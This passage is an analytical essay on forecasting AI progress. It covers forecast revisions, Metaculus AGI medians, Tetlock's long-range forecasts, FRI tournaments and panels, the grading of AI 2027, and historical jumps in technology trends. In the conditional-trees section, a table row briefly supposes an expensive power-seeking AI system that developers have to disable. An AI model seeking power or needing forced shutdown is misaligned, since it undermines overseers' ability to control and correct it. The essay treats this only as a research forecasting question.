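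The AI Futures Project's revision of November 2026 could have been coherent in this sense, because its August model had put the chance of the speed-up behind the revision at less than 4 percent. The project's earlier revisions for bugs in its code are harder to judge this way, because they involved no news about AI. But the same principle applies if a forecaster suspects that unknown mistakes in her model probably make the date too early. She should add the expected delay at once, as Lifland did in December 2025.

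### How far one surprise should move a distant forecast

The right response to a surprising measurement depends on what caused it. Suppose a measure of AI ability has doubled every six months, and a new system scores twice as high as the trend implied. The extra doubling might be measurement noise, a lasting rise in level, or a change in slope from one doubling every six months to two. The table shows how many doublings each explanation adds to the forecast.

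| Explanation | Half a year from now | Four years from now |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0 | 0 |
| Lasting rise in level | 1 | 1 |
| Change of slope | 2 | 9 |

Noise should not change long-term forecasts. A rise in level raises the forecasts for all later dates by the same amount, and a change in slope shifts each forecast in proportion to the time between that change and the date being forecast.

A forecaster who can't tell which explanation is right should average their predictions, weighted by probability. If she gives noise a 50 percent chance, a rise in level 40 percent and a change of slope 10 percent, she should add 0.6 doublings to her forecast for half a year ahead and 1.3 to her forecast for four years ahead. The change of slope accounts for a third of the nearer revision and more than two thirds of the farther one, even though she thinks it unlikely. So two people can agree about a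 new result and about next year but disagree widely about the distant future, because one gives a change of slope a 5 percent chance and the other gives it 20 percent.

### Trend and cycle in economic forecasts

Economists who forecast growth and inflation have to do the same sorting. Crump, Eusepi and colleagues (2025), in *How Do We Learn About the Long Run?*, a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, model how professional forecasters go about it. In their simplest version, the forecaster thinks of a variable such as economic growth as a sum of three parts:

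growth = trend + cycle + noise.

The trend is a random walk, so any change in it persists. The cycle fades, keeping only a fraction φ of its size from one period to the next, and the noise disappears at once. The forecast for h periods ahead is therefore

trend + φ^h × cycle.

As h grows, φ^h shrinks towards zero and only the trend remains. The forecaster can't observe the trend and the cycle separately, so she adds one share of each forecast error to her estimate of the trend and another to her estimate of the cycle. These shares are called *Kalman gains*, after the Kalman filter, a standard statistical method for tracking hidden quantities. Someone who believes the data are very noisy will use small gains.

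For example, suppose growth comes in one percentage point above forecast, and the forecaster adds 0.1 of the error to the trend and 0.5 to the cycle, with φ equal to 0.7 a year (all invented values). She raises next year's forecast by 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.45 points. Her forecast for ten years ahead rises by only 0.11 points, nearly all of it from the trend. But an extra 0.1 points of growth every year adds up, steepening the path of the economy's size, whereas a temporary burst of growth raises that path permanently without making it steeper.

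Crump and colleagues tested the model on individual forecasts from Blue Chip Economic Indicators, a monthly survey of about 50 respondents, including banks, manufacturers and consultancies. The data cover 16 US variables from 1998 to 2016, and the longest forecasts look seven to 11 years ahead. Almost all the forecasters changed their long-run forecasts over time. The forecasters who were most optimistic about the near term were often not the most optimistic about the long term, but the ranking of forecasters by optimism hardly changed from one long-term horizon to another. The model predicts this pattern because the cycle affects only the nearer forecasts.

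The study also compared short-run and long-run revisions from 1998 to 2006, the years for which the researchers could follow individual forecasters from one survey to the next. The two were related for all 16 variables. For ten of these, forecasters also appeared to draw on short-run news about other variables. For instance, long-run forecasts of corporate profits responded much more to news about unemployment, economic growth and interest rates than to news about profits.

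These results show how experts revise their forecasts, not whether the revisions were the right size. Crump and colleagues deliberately don't assume that forecasters are rational, and their model allows gains that are too large or too small. Economic forecasters can also learn from many past cycles how quickly deviations fade. In AI, the run of comparable data is short and the latest measurements are very uncertain, so it is hard to justify any particular split between noise, level and slope. The long-term forecast depends heavily on that split.

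### Finding signposts with conditional trees

Forecasters also need to know which near-term questions are worth asking. Between 2022 and 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tested a method for finding them. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as a fall in the world's population below 5,000.

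A *conditional tree* starts from the long-term question and branches into earlier events that would make the outcome more or less likely. The researchers interviewed 21 experts, most of whom worked on AI risk, and three superforecasters, generalists with excellent forecasting records. Each interviewee estimated the probability of extinction, named events that had at least a 10 percent chance of happening and would substantially change that estimate, and gave a revised estimate for the case where each event happened. The events had to be informative about the outcome but didn't have to cause it. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions precise enough to resolve.

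Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their view of the risk. The researchers used these estimates to calculate each question's *value of information*, which is how far its answer would be expected to move the long-term forecast. A question scores low if the event almost certainly won't happen, even if it would be alarming, or if it would hardly change anyone's mind. Each score is a percentage of the maximum, so it gives the share of uncertainty about extinction that the answer would be expected to remove.

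| Question | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% |
| AI systems take away basic freedoms or assets from part of a country's population | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning | 1.68% |
| Developers have to disable an expensive AI system that seeks power | 1.59% |
| Pathogens capable of causing extinction become feasible | 1.37% |
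| Best of ten popular questions from forecasting platforms | 0.28% |

The ten popular questions were the AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two platforms. Nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison scored higher than all ten. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). Among questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was 11 but not statistically significant.

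Even the best signposts were expected to resolve little uncertainty. The hypothetical benchmark above would remove about 7 percent of the uncertainty about the milestone for 2035, measured by variance. That is slightly more than the figure for the top question in the FRI study, although the comparison is rough because the measures may differ. The top question is also of limited use as a warning, because it resolves positively only after AI has killed large numbers of people.

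The scores depend heavily on who gave them. The eight superforecasters were relatively sceptical of extinction risk and spent no more than a minute on each question. They tended to value questions about concrete harm, while the experts put more weight on advanced abilities and on whether developers had succeeded in making AI systems safe. McCaslin and colleagues consider the evidence for this difference weak because so few people took part. The scores also measure how much people expect to change their minds, and no one can check whether they do until the questions start to resolve in 2030.

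Conditional forecasting may be a separate skill. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions. But in FRI's tests about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

### The Metaculus medians in 2025 and 2026

Metaculus has collected public forecasts on two AI questions since 2020, so its records show how a crowd revises its forecast of a distant event. According to a forum post preserved by Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) requires a system to pass a hard Turing test (holding a conversation that people can't distinguish from a human's), assemble a complicated model car, and score highly on academic and programming tests. *When will the first weakly general AI system be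 devised* (2020) asks about a less demanding milestone. The table gives the median dates, with the range covering the middle half of the probability in brackets.

| Date of forecast | General AI | Weakly general AI |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | July 2032 (Nov 2027 – Dec 2041) | April 2027 (Jan 2026 – June 2030) |
| June 2026 | February 2033 (March 2029 – June 2041) | June 2028 (Nov 2026 – March 2032) |
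| October 2026 | November 2030 (March 2028 – Oct 2036) | September 2027 (Sept 2026 – Nov 2029) |

Both medians moved later over ten months, then jumped earlier within about four months. The general AI median also fluctuated in between, from April 2033 in late February 2026 to September 2032 in mid-March, according to copies of the page kept by Longterm Wiki. In early 2025 it was April 2030 on Metaculus, so by October 2026 it had returned close to its value of about 20 months earlier.

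The rule against predictable drift applies to probabilities and averages but not to medians, so the slow movement towards later dates doesn't necessarily break it. If an event has a 60 percent chance of happening in 2030 and a 40 percent chance of happening in 2040, the median is 2030. Once the true date becomes known, the median can only stay at 2030 or move ten years later.

The median forecast date also moves later when time passes without the event. In August 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave weakly general AI a 25 percent chance of arriving by early January 2026. When that date passed without an arrival, a coherent forecaster with no other news would have removed that quarter of the probability and scaled up the rest. Her new median would be the date by which 62.5 percent of the original probability had accumulated. That date lies between the old median of April 2027 and the old upper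 quartile of June 2030, probably in 2028. In June 2026, the Metaculus median was June 2028. For general AI, removing only about 3 percent of the probability in this way would be enough to explain the seven-month delay. Coherent forecasters could therefore have produced these delays even though AI systems were improving quickly.

The median forecast for general AI moved 27 months earlier between June and October 2026, but the distribution was so wide that this required only a moderate change in probability. Interpolating between the June quartiles gives a probability of about 35 percent for arrival by early November 2030. By October, that probability had risen to 50 percent on Metaculus. Under the p/r limit, such a rise could have had a probability of up to 70 percent in advance, so it didn't require rare news.

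None of this shows that the crowd was coherent. The rule concerns the average over all the ways the news might have turned out, and only one of them happened. The crowd also changed. The general AI question had 1,741 forecasters in August 2025 and about 1,900 in June 2026, and some may not have updated old forecasts. A median can move because different people are forecasting, even if nobody has changed their mind. A real test would need probabilities for fixed dates, from the same people, on many separate questions. If upward revisions tended to follow upward revisions, the forecasters would be reacting too slowly to news, and if revisions tended to reverse, they would be overreacting.

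Some evidence suggests that forecasters react slowly. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters, AI experts, the general public and he himself had all expected slower progress over the previous 18 months than occurred, while the leaders of AI companies had mostly been slightly too optimistic. But these forecasts all concerned the same technology over the same months, so a single unexpected acceleration could have made most of them wrong together. Their shared error would show incoherence only if the forecasters could have known in advance which way they were likely to be wrong.

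## Whether accuracy at short range carries over to long range

No one can yet score a forecast of what AI will be able to do in 2040, so people deciding whether to believe one usually look at the forecaster's record on questions that have already resolved. This makes sense only if accuracy at short range carries over to long range. Hindcasts of technology costs offer limited evidence on whether it does, because they test a mechanical rule on measured data series, while most long-term AI forecasts rest at least partly on human judgement.

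The obvious check is to compare old long-range forecasts with what happened. Luke Muehlhauser tried this for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know how far to rely on forecasts of ten years or more. His main finding was that we can learn very little from past forecasting exercises.

### Why old long-range forecasts are hard to score

Many old forecasts are too vague to mark right or wrong. One from 1964 was that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser notes that the internet could make this true in different decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. Another forecast from 1964 was that there would be "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but it is unclear whether a machine that could only pass IQ tests would count. Precise forecasts can also be hard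 to check. A 1967 forecast was that about 232 million people aged 14 and over would live in the United States in 2000. The two sources available for checking this gave substantially different figures, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and over.

Even when anyone can check a forecast, it is hard to judge the forecaster's skill if she didn't give a probability. A forecaster who is right half the time is well calibrated if she claimed 50 percent confidence, but overconfident if she claimed 90. Her score is also hard to interpret without a baseline, such as a simple extrapolation, to show how hard the questions were. Muehlhauser found that most forecasting exercises lacked both probabilities and baselines. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with the best-known studies went back to check them, so the forecasters had little incentive to be accurate.

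Muehlhauser thought psychologist Philip Tetlock's work came closest to avoiding these problems. Most questions in Tetlock's Good Judgment Project looked only one to six months ahead, though some ran longer. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters were on the right side of 50 percent about as often as they would have been by chance. Superforecasters did much better, and were about as accurate at 375 days as at 125. He considered this compatible with a fairly slow decline in accuracy at longer distances, though that extrapolates from a span of about one year. Tetlock's earlier project, Expert Political Judgment, had included some 25-year questions, but they had not yet resolved.

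### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997, scored in 2022

Tetlock and colleagues scored those questions after the last one resolved in 2022. In 1988, 13 forecasters had estimated how likely each of 21 countries or groups was to declare itself a nuclear power, proven by a test explosion, within five, ten and 25 years. In 1997, 34 forecasters answered similar questions about 21 candidates and about 40 possible border changes and secessions. Four forecasters in 1988 and 11 in 1997 counted as experts on proliferation (the spread of nuclear weapons), and nine in 1997 counted as experts on borders. The others were well-educated generalists or specialists in other fields.

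The researchers used the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90 percent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. For comparison, they also scored two simple rules. The first always predicts no change, and the second gives every case the same probability, equal to the share of cases in which a change occurred. The second rule is hard to beat because it uses a share no one could have known in advance.

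| Average Brier score | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation: experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Proliferation: others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Proliferation: same probability for all | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Proliferation: no change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders: experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: same probability for all | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
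| Borders: no change | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

The proliferation experts clearly beat the non-experts at forecasting 25 years ahead. They gave an average probability of 72 percent to the countries that became declared nuclear powers and 9 percent to those that did not, while non-experts gave 52 and 13 percent. When experts gave a probability above 50 percent, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for non-experts. This went against Tetlock and colleagues' suspicion that experts would exaggerate the danger their careers depended on.

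Expertise made no difference in forecasting border changes. Over 25 years, border experts gave changes that happened an average probability of 37 percent, and non-experts gave them 41 percent. Tetlock and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the requirements for building a nuclear bomb follow from well-understood engineering, while political science has no comparable account of why states break up. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006.

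The experts' success on proliferation depends on very few events, since only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status. The statistical comparison uses 126 combinations of country and period, but many involve the same three countries, so the reported significance (p < 0.001) probably exaggerates the strength of the evidence.

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses in the study. The samples were small, and the 1988 forecasters counted as experts if they agreed with a single statement about their careers. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country. They could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points, so 65 percent of all answers were zero. To give forecasters a fair chance, the researchers also chose subjects that move slowly, unlike AI in the 2020s, and they concede that this amounted to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

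### How fast accuracy fell

Average error rose by about 0.002 with each additional year of forecast range for proliferation and 0.005 for borders. Part of this rise occurred because fewer events happen over short periods, not because forecasters know less about the distant future. Only one of the 42 proliferation questions had a positive outcome within five years, compared with five within 25, so anyone who gave every event a probability of zero would have had an almost perfect five-year score.

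Comparing forecasters with the rule that gives every case the same probability removes most of this effect. The proliferation experts were no better than the rule at five years, when there was only one event to predict, but their error was about two thirds lower than the rule's at ten years and half lower at 25. The border forecasters' error was about a third lower than the rule's at five and ten years but only an eighth lower at 25. The proliferation experts therefore kept more of their advantage after the first decade than the border forecasters, who lost most of it.

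Tetlock and colleagues suggest that accuracy decays more slowly for forecasters who do well early on. If so, a good short-range record would be a reason to trust someone's long-range forecasts. But their evidence comes from only two subjects, nuclear programmes and borders, and the choice of subjects could explain the pattern. A nuclear programme takes many years and leaves traces, so the same facts may help at five years and at 25, while a border can move because of a war that nobody was planning when the forecast was made.

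They also extended the curves beyond the data. On this projection, after a little more than 50 years, border forecasts would be no better than always answering 50 percent, while the proliferation experts would still beat that rule after 100 years. But answering 50 percent is a poor strategy for rare events. It always scores 0.25, which is worse than the 0.12 that predicting no change scored on the 25-year proliferation questions.

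Averaging several people's forecasts improved accuracy most at 25 years. At five and ten years, a more complicated method designed to combine forecasters' private knowledge did better than a plain average, but at 25 years the plain average was slightly better. Tetlock and colleagues infer that forecasters disagreed about the nearer future partly because they knew different things, while much of their disagreement about the distant future was random error, which averaging cancels.

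### Compounding and the risk of nuclear war

The researchers also checked whether people's 1988 and 1997 forecasts for different periods were consistent. They used the compounding formula to calculate the ten-year and 25-year probabilities implied by each five-year probability. If the risk stays constant, for example, a forecaster who gave 20 percent for five years should give 36 percent for ten and 67 percent for 25. The actual answers differed from the implied ones by an average of 8 percentage points. People who gave 10 percent or more for five years mostly raised their forecasts too little for the longer periods.

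The proliferation experts seemed to come closest to the formula, and Tetlock and colleagues take this as a sign that coherent forecasters are also more accurate. The evidence is thin, since expertise had no significant effect on the size of the gap (p = 0.31). The answer scale also distorts the test by forcing forecasters to round. Someone who believed the risk was 4 percent over five years had to write down zero. The same risk compounds to 18 percent over 25 years, which rounds to 20, so a coherent forecaster would appear to jump from zero to 20 percent.

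In 1997 the forecasters also estimated the probability that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Proliferation experts gave 5 percent for the next ten years and 11 percent for the next 25, compared with 13 and 18 percent for the others. No one did, so the experts scored better. But for the next 100 years, the experts gave 40 percent and the others 42. The experts' better record is therefore no reason to revise the 100-year estimate, because the two groups nearly agree on it.

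Luck also affects which group scores better. Had a nuclear war broken out between 1997 and 2007, the experts would have had an average Brier score of 0.85 over the two resolved periods and the others 0.73, and the ranking would have reversed. Sempere describes the general problem in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*. If a catastrophe has a 2 percent chance of happening each year, then until it happens, people who say 2 percent will have a worse record than people who say zero. The people who say zero have an 82 percent chance of still being ahead after ten years.

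Sempere also suspects that forecasters who succeed at short range learn habits that fail at long range. Expecting things to change more slowly than people think is a good rule for questions that close in a few months, but it could be a bad one for questions about the next 20 years. Forecasters may not notice that they rely on the rule, and long-range questions resolve too slowly for them to learn from their mistakes.

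### AI forecasts from 2022

The best-documented test of such habits on AI is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran between June and October 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics forecast near-term developments and long-term risks to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

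| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic and professional knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

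Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. The four results are not independent tests, though, because the same general improvement in language models produced them all. A forecaster who underestimated that improvement would have been wrong about all four.

Forecasters in the same tournament erred in the opposite direction on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median domain expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Experts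 may be optimistic about their own field, in which case the AI experts did better partly because AI happened to progress quickly.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual forecasters did not beat two mechanical rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slowly changing quantities, which suit such rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not clearly beat extending the trend.

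### Whether accurate forecasters agree about the long term

One purpose of the tournament was to find out whether people who forecast well at short range hold particular views about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. So far, the correlations between near-term accuracy and estimates of long-term risks are all close to zero, and none is statistically significant. Forecasters' short-range accuracy scores are therefore almost no help in deciding whether to believe the optimists or the pessimists about AI.

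This result is weaker evidence than it may look. Participants' scores came from 38 questions, several of them about hydrogen or carbon capture, so they are a noisy measure of skill at forecasting AI, and noise pulls any real correlation towards zero. Participants were also similar in accuracy, which makes a correlation harder to detect. Accurate participants disagreed about the long term as much as everyone else did, but some of them may turn out to be right, so the test cannot show whether accuracy itself carries over.

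A survey devoted to AI gave a similar answer. In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, Epoch AI analysed forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, most of them early in their careers. Half expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They predicted results on AI research benchmarks about as accurately as people who gave later dates. The later group did slightly better, but chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.39).

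People who expected such machines by 2030 had tended to predict faster progress on the benchmarks. This did not make them consistently more or less accurate, because progress exceeded the median forecast on some benchmarks and fell short on others. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the median forecast was 62 percent and the best score was 82. On SWE-bench Verified, the forecast was 88 percent and the score was 81. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was almost exactly right.

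Forecasters can also disagree about the long term for reasons that can't be tested with benchmarks. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland, who expects advanced AI early, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that it is decades away. One crucial disagreement between them is over how much benchmark progress reveals about progress towards AI that can replace human workers. Two people who expect the same scores next year will have the same near-term record even if their long-term dates are far apart, so only a near-term prediction on which they disagree could distinguish them.

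### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in the industry and superforecasters, along with members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their forecasts, collected between 20 April and 11 May 2026, of the longest 80 percent time horizon at the end of the year. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public.

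On 8 May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its results at 3 hours and 6 minutes. This already exceeded the public's median and was within half an hour of the other medians, with more than seven months of the year left. The rise was this fast partly because of when METR updates its results. They change only when it adds a model, so the baseline of 1.5 hours may already have been out of date.

The experts' forecast was a fairly reasonable extension of a trend. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months implies a doubling time of about 216 days, close to METR's long-run rate of 196 days. But models released since 2023 had improved much faster than the long-run rate, so the experts had in effect extrapolated from the longest available data window.

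The panel's longer forecasts implied a much sharper slowdown. The median expert gave even odds that the 80 percent horizon would reach eight hours by 2030, while the median superforecaster said 2028 and the public 2037. At METR's long-run rate, Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours would grow to eight by early 2027. For the experts, going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight by 2030 means one and a quarter doublings in three to four years, or one doubling every two and a half to three years. These figures are group medians, so no one expert necessarily made both forecasts, but as a group the experts expected growth to slow to about a quarter of its long-run rate or less. They may have had good reasons to expect this, but there were none in the near-term record.

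The panel's forecast for AGI was later still. FRI defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms nine in ten professionals on at least 90 percent of the job's useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent probability that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do agree by then, the median year is 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

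The figure of 2050 leaves out the 20 percent chance that AGI does not arrive this century. With that chance included, AGI becomes as likely as not by about 2057, based on a rough interpolation between the experts' median and upper quartile. But the definition of AGI is demanding, so a panelist could expect rapid progress in software and still think that some professions will remain beyond AI's abilities for decades. An underestimate of the time horizon therefore need not move the date for AGI by much.

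### Whether misses changed long-term views

The panel had not answered the AGI question before, so there is no earlier date to compare with 2050. But in the summer of 2025 it had answered another long-term question, about how important AI will be by 2040. Panelists rated this on a scale where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

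FRI compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between the groups. One would expect these increases if people had learned from underestimating AI, and superforecasters, who had underestimated it more in 2022, moved further. But while 15 percent of participants raised their answers by more than one level, 11 percent lowered theirs by more than one. The survey also cannot show whether panelists changed their answers because of missed forecasts or because of new products and news coverage.

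A single result shifts short-range forecasts more than long-range ones. OpenAI's announcement of o3 in December 2024 raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2 percent to about 25 percent. Epoch AI found that the median forecast for the end of 2025 was about 30 percent too low before the announcement and about 10 percent too high after it. The forecasters overreacted slightly, and they found this out within a year. Anyone who revises a forecast for 2050 after a similar surprise will wait decades to learn whether they changed it by the right amount.

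### AI 2027 after its first year

People who expected very fast progress erred in the other direction. The scenario *AI 2027* contained dated predictions for 2025, which its forecasters graded in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each measurable prediction, they estimated how fast progress had been compared with the scenario. Overall, they put it at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule.

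In the scenario, the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. The actual top score was 74.5 percent, so the gain was about a fifth of the predicted one. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October, not in June as predicted, but its revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The 421 forecasters in the other survey also overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified and underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to earn a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the figure was about $30 billion.

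The overall grade depends on several choices. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which mostly grew on schedule, so the forecasters averaged over categories. The mean over individual predictions would have been 0.75, and the median 0.84. The grade for time horizons depends on which prediction is used. Progress was 0.66 times as fast as in the graph published with the scenario, but that graph contained an error, and progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the underlying model. The speed-up that AI gives to software research also scored badly, mostly because the forecasters had since lowered their estimate of the speed-up in early 2025, the starting point, rather than because growth was slow.

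The AI Futures Project got a new date by lengthening the scenario's timeline. In the scenario, published in April 2025, AI systems automate coding and then surpass humans at everything during 2027, about 21 to 32 months after publication. Dividing both figures by 0.65 gives 32 and 49 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the project put the period at mid-2028 to mid-2030. Changing only the average, to the median pace of 0.84, would have moved the end of the unadjusted range about a year earlier, to mid-2028.

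Progress slower than the scenario's also doesn't prove its forecasters wrong. If the scenario's timeline is stretched by the same factor, its superhuman coder would arrive in about March 2028 instead of March 2027. That is still no later than Kokotajlo's own forecast of 2028 or Lifland's of 2030, so the grade is hard to interpret as a record of individual skill.

The slower pace did not last. In April 2026, and again later that year, the project's forecasters moved their dates earlier. They had warned in the grading that even a second year of data would probably not be enough to tell with much confidence whether the scenario's rapid takeover of AI research would begin in 2027.

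### Separating skill, subject and distance

Tetlock and colleagues estimated that distance and expertise together accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in forecast error, both for proliferation and for borders. Most of the rest came from differences between cases (forecasting that Sweden will not build a bomb is easy at any distance) and from chance. The subject also mattered more than expertise. At 25 years, border experts had three times the error of proliferation experts, while non-experts on proliferation had 1.6 times the error of experts on proliferation.

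In the survey of 421 people, the reliability of forecasts about a year ahead varied by subject within AI. Some participants gave ranges meant to contain the outcome 80 percent of the time. Their ranges contained it 87 percent of the time for SWE-bench Verified, 70 percent for Cybench and only 58 percent for the revenue of AI companies. Largely the same people were slightly underconfident about SWE-bench Verified and badly overconfident about revenue. A good record on benchmarks is therefore weak evidence of skill at forecasting AI's economic effects, even one year ahead.

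Engaged forecasters are much more skilled than the general public, but superforecasters and specialists differ little in skill. In the 2022 tournament, averaging many forecasts improved accuracy far more than choosing one of these two groups over the other would have. The averages were still badly wrong about AI, because averaging cannot remove an error that most forecasters share.

There are almost no measurements of how the accuracy of AI forecasts changes with their time horizon, because the longest forecasts scored in these exercises looked about three years ahead. The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1 percent and domain experts at 9 percent. FRI can then check whether the people who forecast best over three years also did best over eight.

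## How often past technologies jumped ahead of trend

Even a forecaster with an excellent record has to decide how much probability to assign to a sudden jump. Farmer and Lafond's cost data showed little sign of extreme shocks but could easily have missed rare ones. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, looked directly for sudden jumps in the history of technology.

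### How AI Impacts measured a jump

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how researchers collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly. They asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty, and searched Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs. They then chose one or more measures of progress for each case they investigated, based largely on which data they could find. For the cotton gin, which removes seeds from cotton, a measure could be the weight of cotton one worker cleaned in a day or the cost of cleaning it.

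For each new record, the researchers worked out the trend up to that point. They treated it as linear or exponential unless it was clearly something else, and used the average rate between an early record and the latest one. The size of the jump, in years, is then

(new record − old record) / (earlier yearly rate) − years since the old record.

Korzekwa (2020), in *Description vs simulated prediction*, gives the George Washington Bridge as an example. Between 1826 and 1929, the longest span of any suspension bridge grew from 176 to 564 metres, or about 3.77 metres a year. The new bridge opened in 1931 with a span of 1,067 metres. The extra 503 metres would have taken 133.5 years at the old rate. Subtracting the two years since the last record leaves a jump of about 132 years. Because of this subtraction, a record that stands still for a century and then returns to the trend in one step does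 not count as a jump.

An exponential trend gives a much smaller jump for the same bridge. Growth from 176 to 564 metres in 103 years is about 1.1 percent a year, and at that rate the new span was 54 years early. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length* uses a linear trend but says that neither a linear nor an exponential trend fits the record well, and that the sizes of the jumps depend on which is used.

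AI Impacts calls a jump *moderate* if it is worth 10 to 100 years of progress and *large* if it is worth more. It calls a jump *robust* if a researcher judged that it clearly departed from an established trend, so this label depends on opinion as well as calculation.

### Ten large jumps

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports results for 37 trends, although the project's summary tables count 38. Ten events produced a large, robust jump in at least one trend.

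| Event | Measure | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
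| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Bridge span | 132 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per weight | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of a superconductor | 140 |

Another five events produced robust jumps of 10 to 100 years. A further 48 put progress on some measure at least ten years ahead of the extrapolated trend, but the earlier data were too noisy, short or sparse for Grace to consider these jumps clearly remarkable.

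### Why these figures are not a base rate

AI Impacts found at least one large, robust jump in 32 percent of the trends. The researchers were looking for abrupt cases, so this percentage is not a good estimate of the chance of such a jump in a technology picked at random. AI Impacts treats its figures as at most a loose upper bound on the frequency in similar trends.

Whether an event counts as a jump also depends on the measure. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of trend in power per weight, but they were not clearly cheaper than conventional explosives for the same effect. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words. Grace calculates that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship, so the telegraph's 2,085-year jump applies only to short messages. Anyone who chooses the measure after the event can often find one that jumped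 and another that didn't.

Sparse data can create apparent jumps. Two little-known cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, each appear to be more than a thousand years ahead of trend, but AI Impacts suspects this is because so little is known about the machines that came before them. For book production, the researchers had only one figure for every 50 or 100 years, so a result a century ahead of trend was not unusual.

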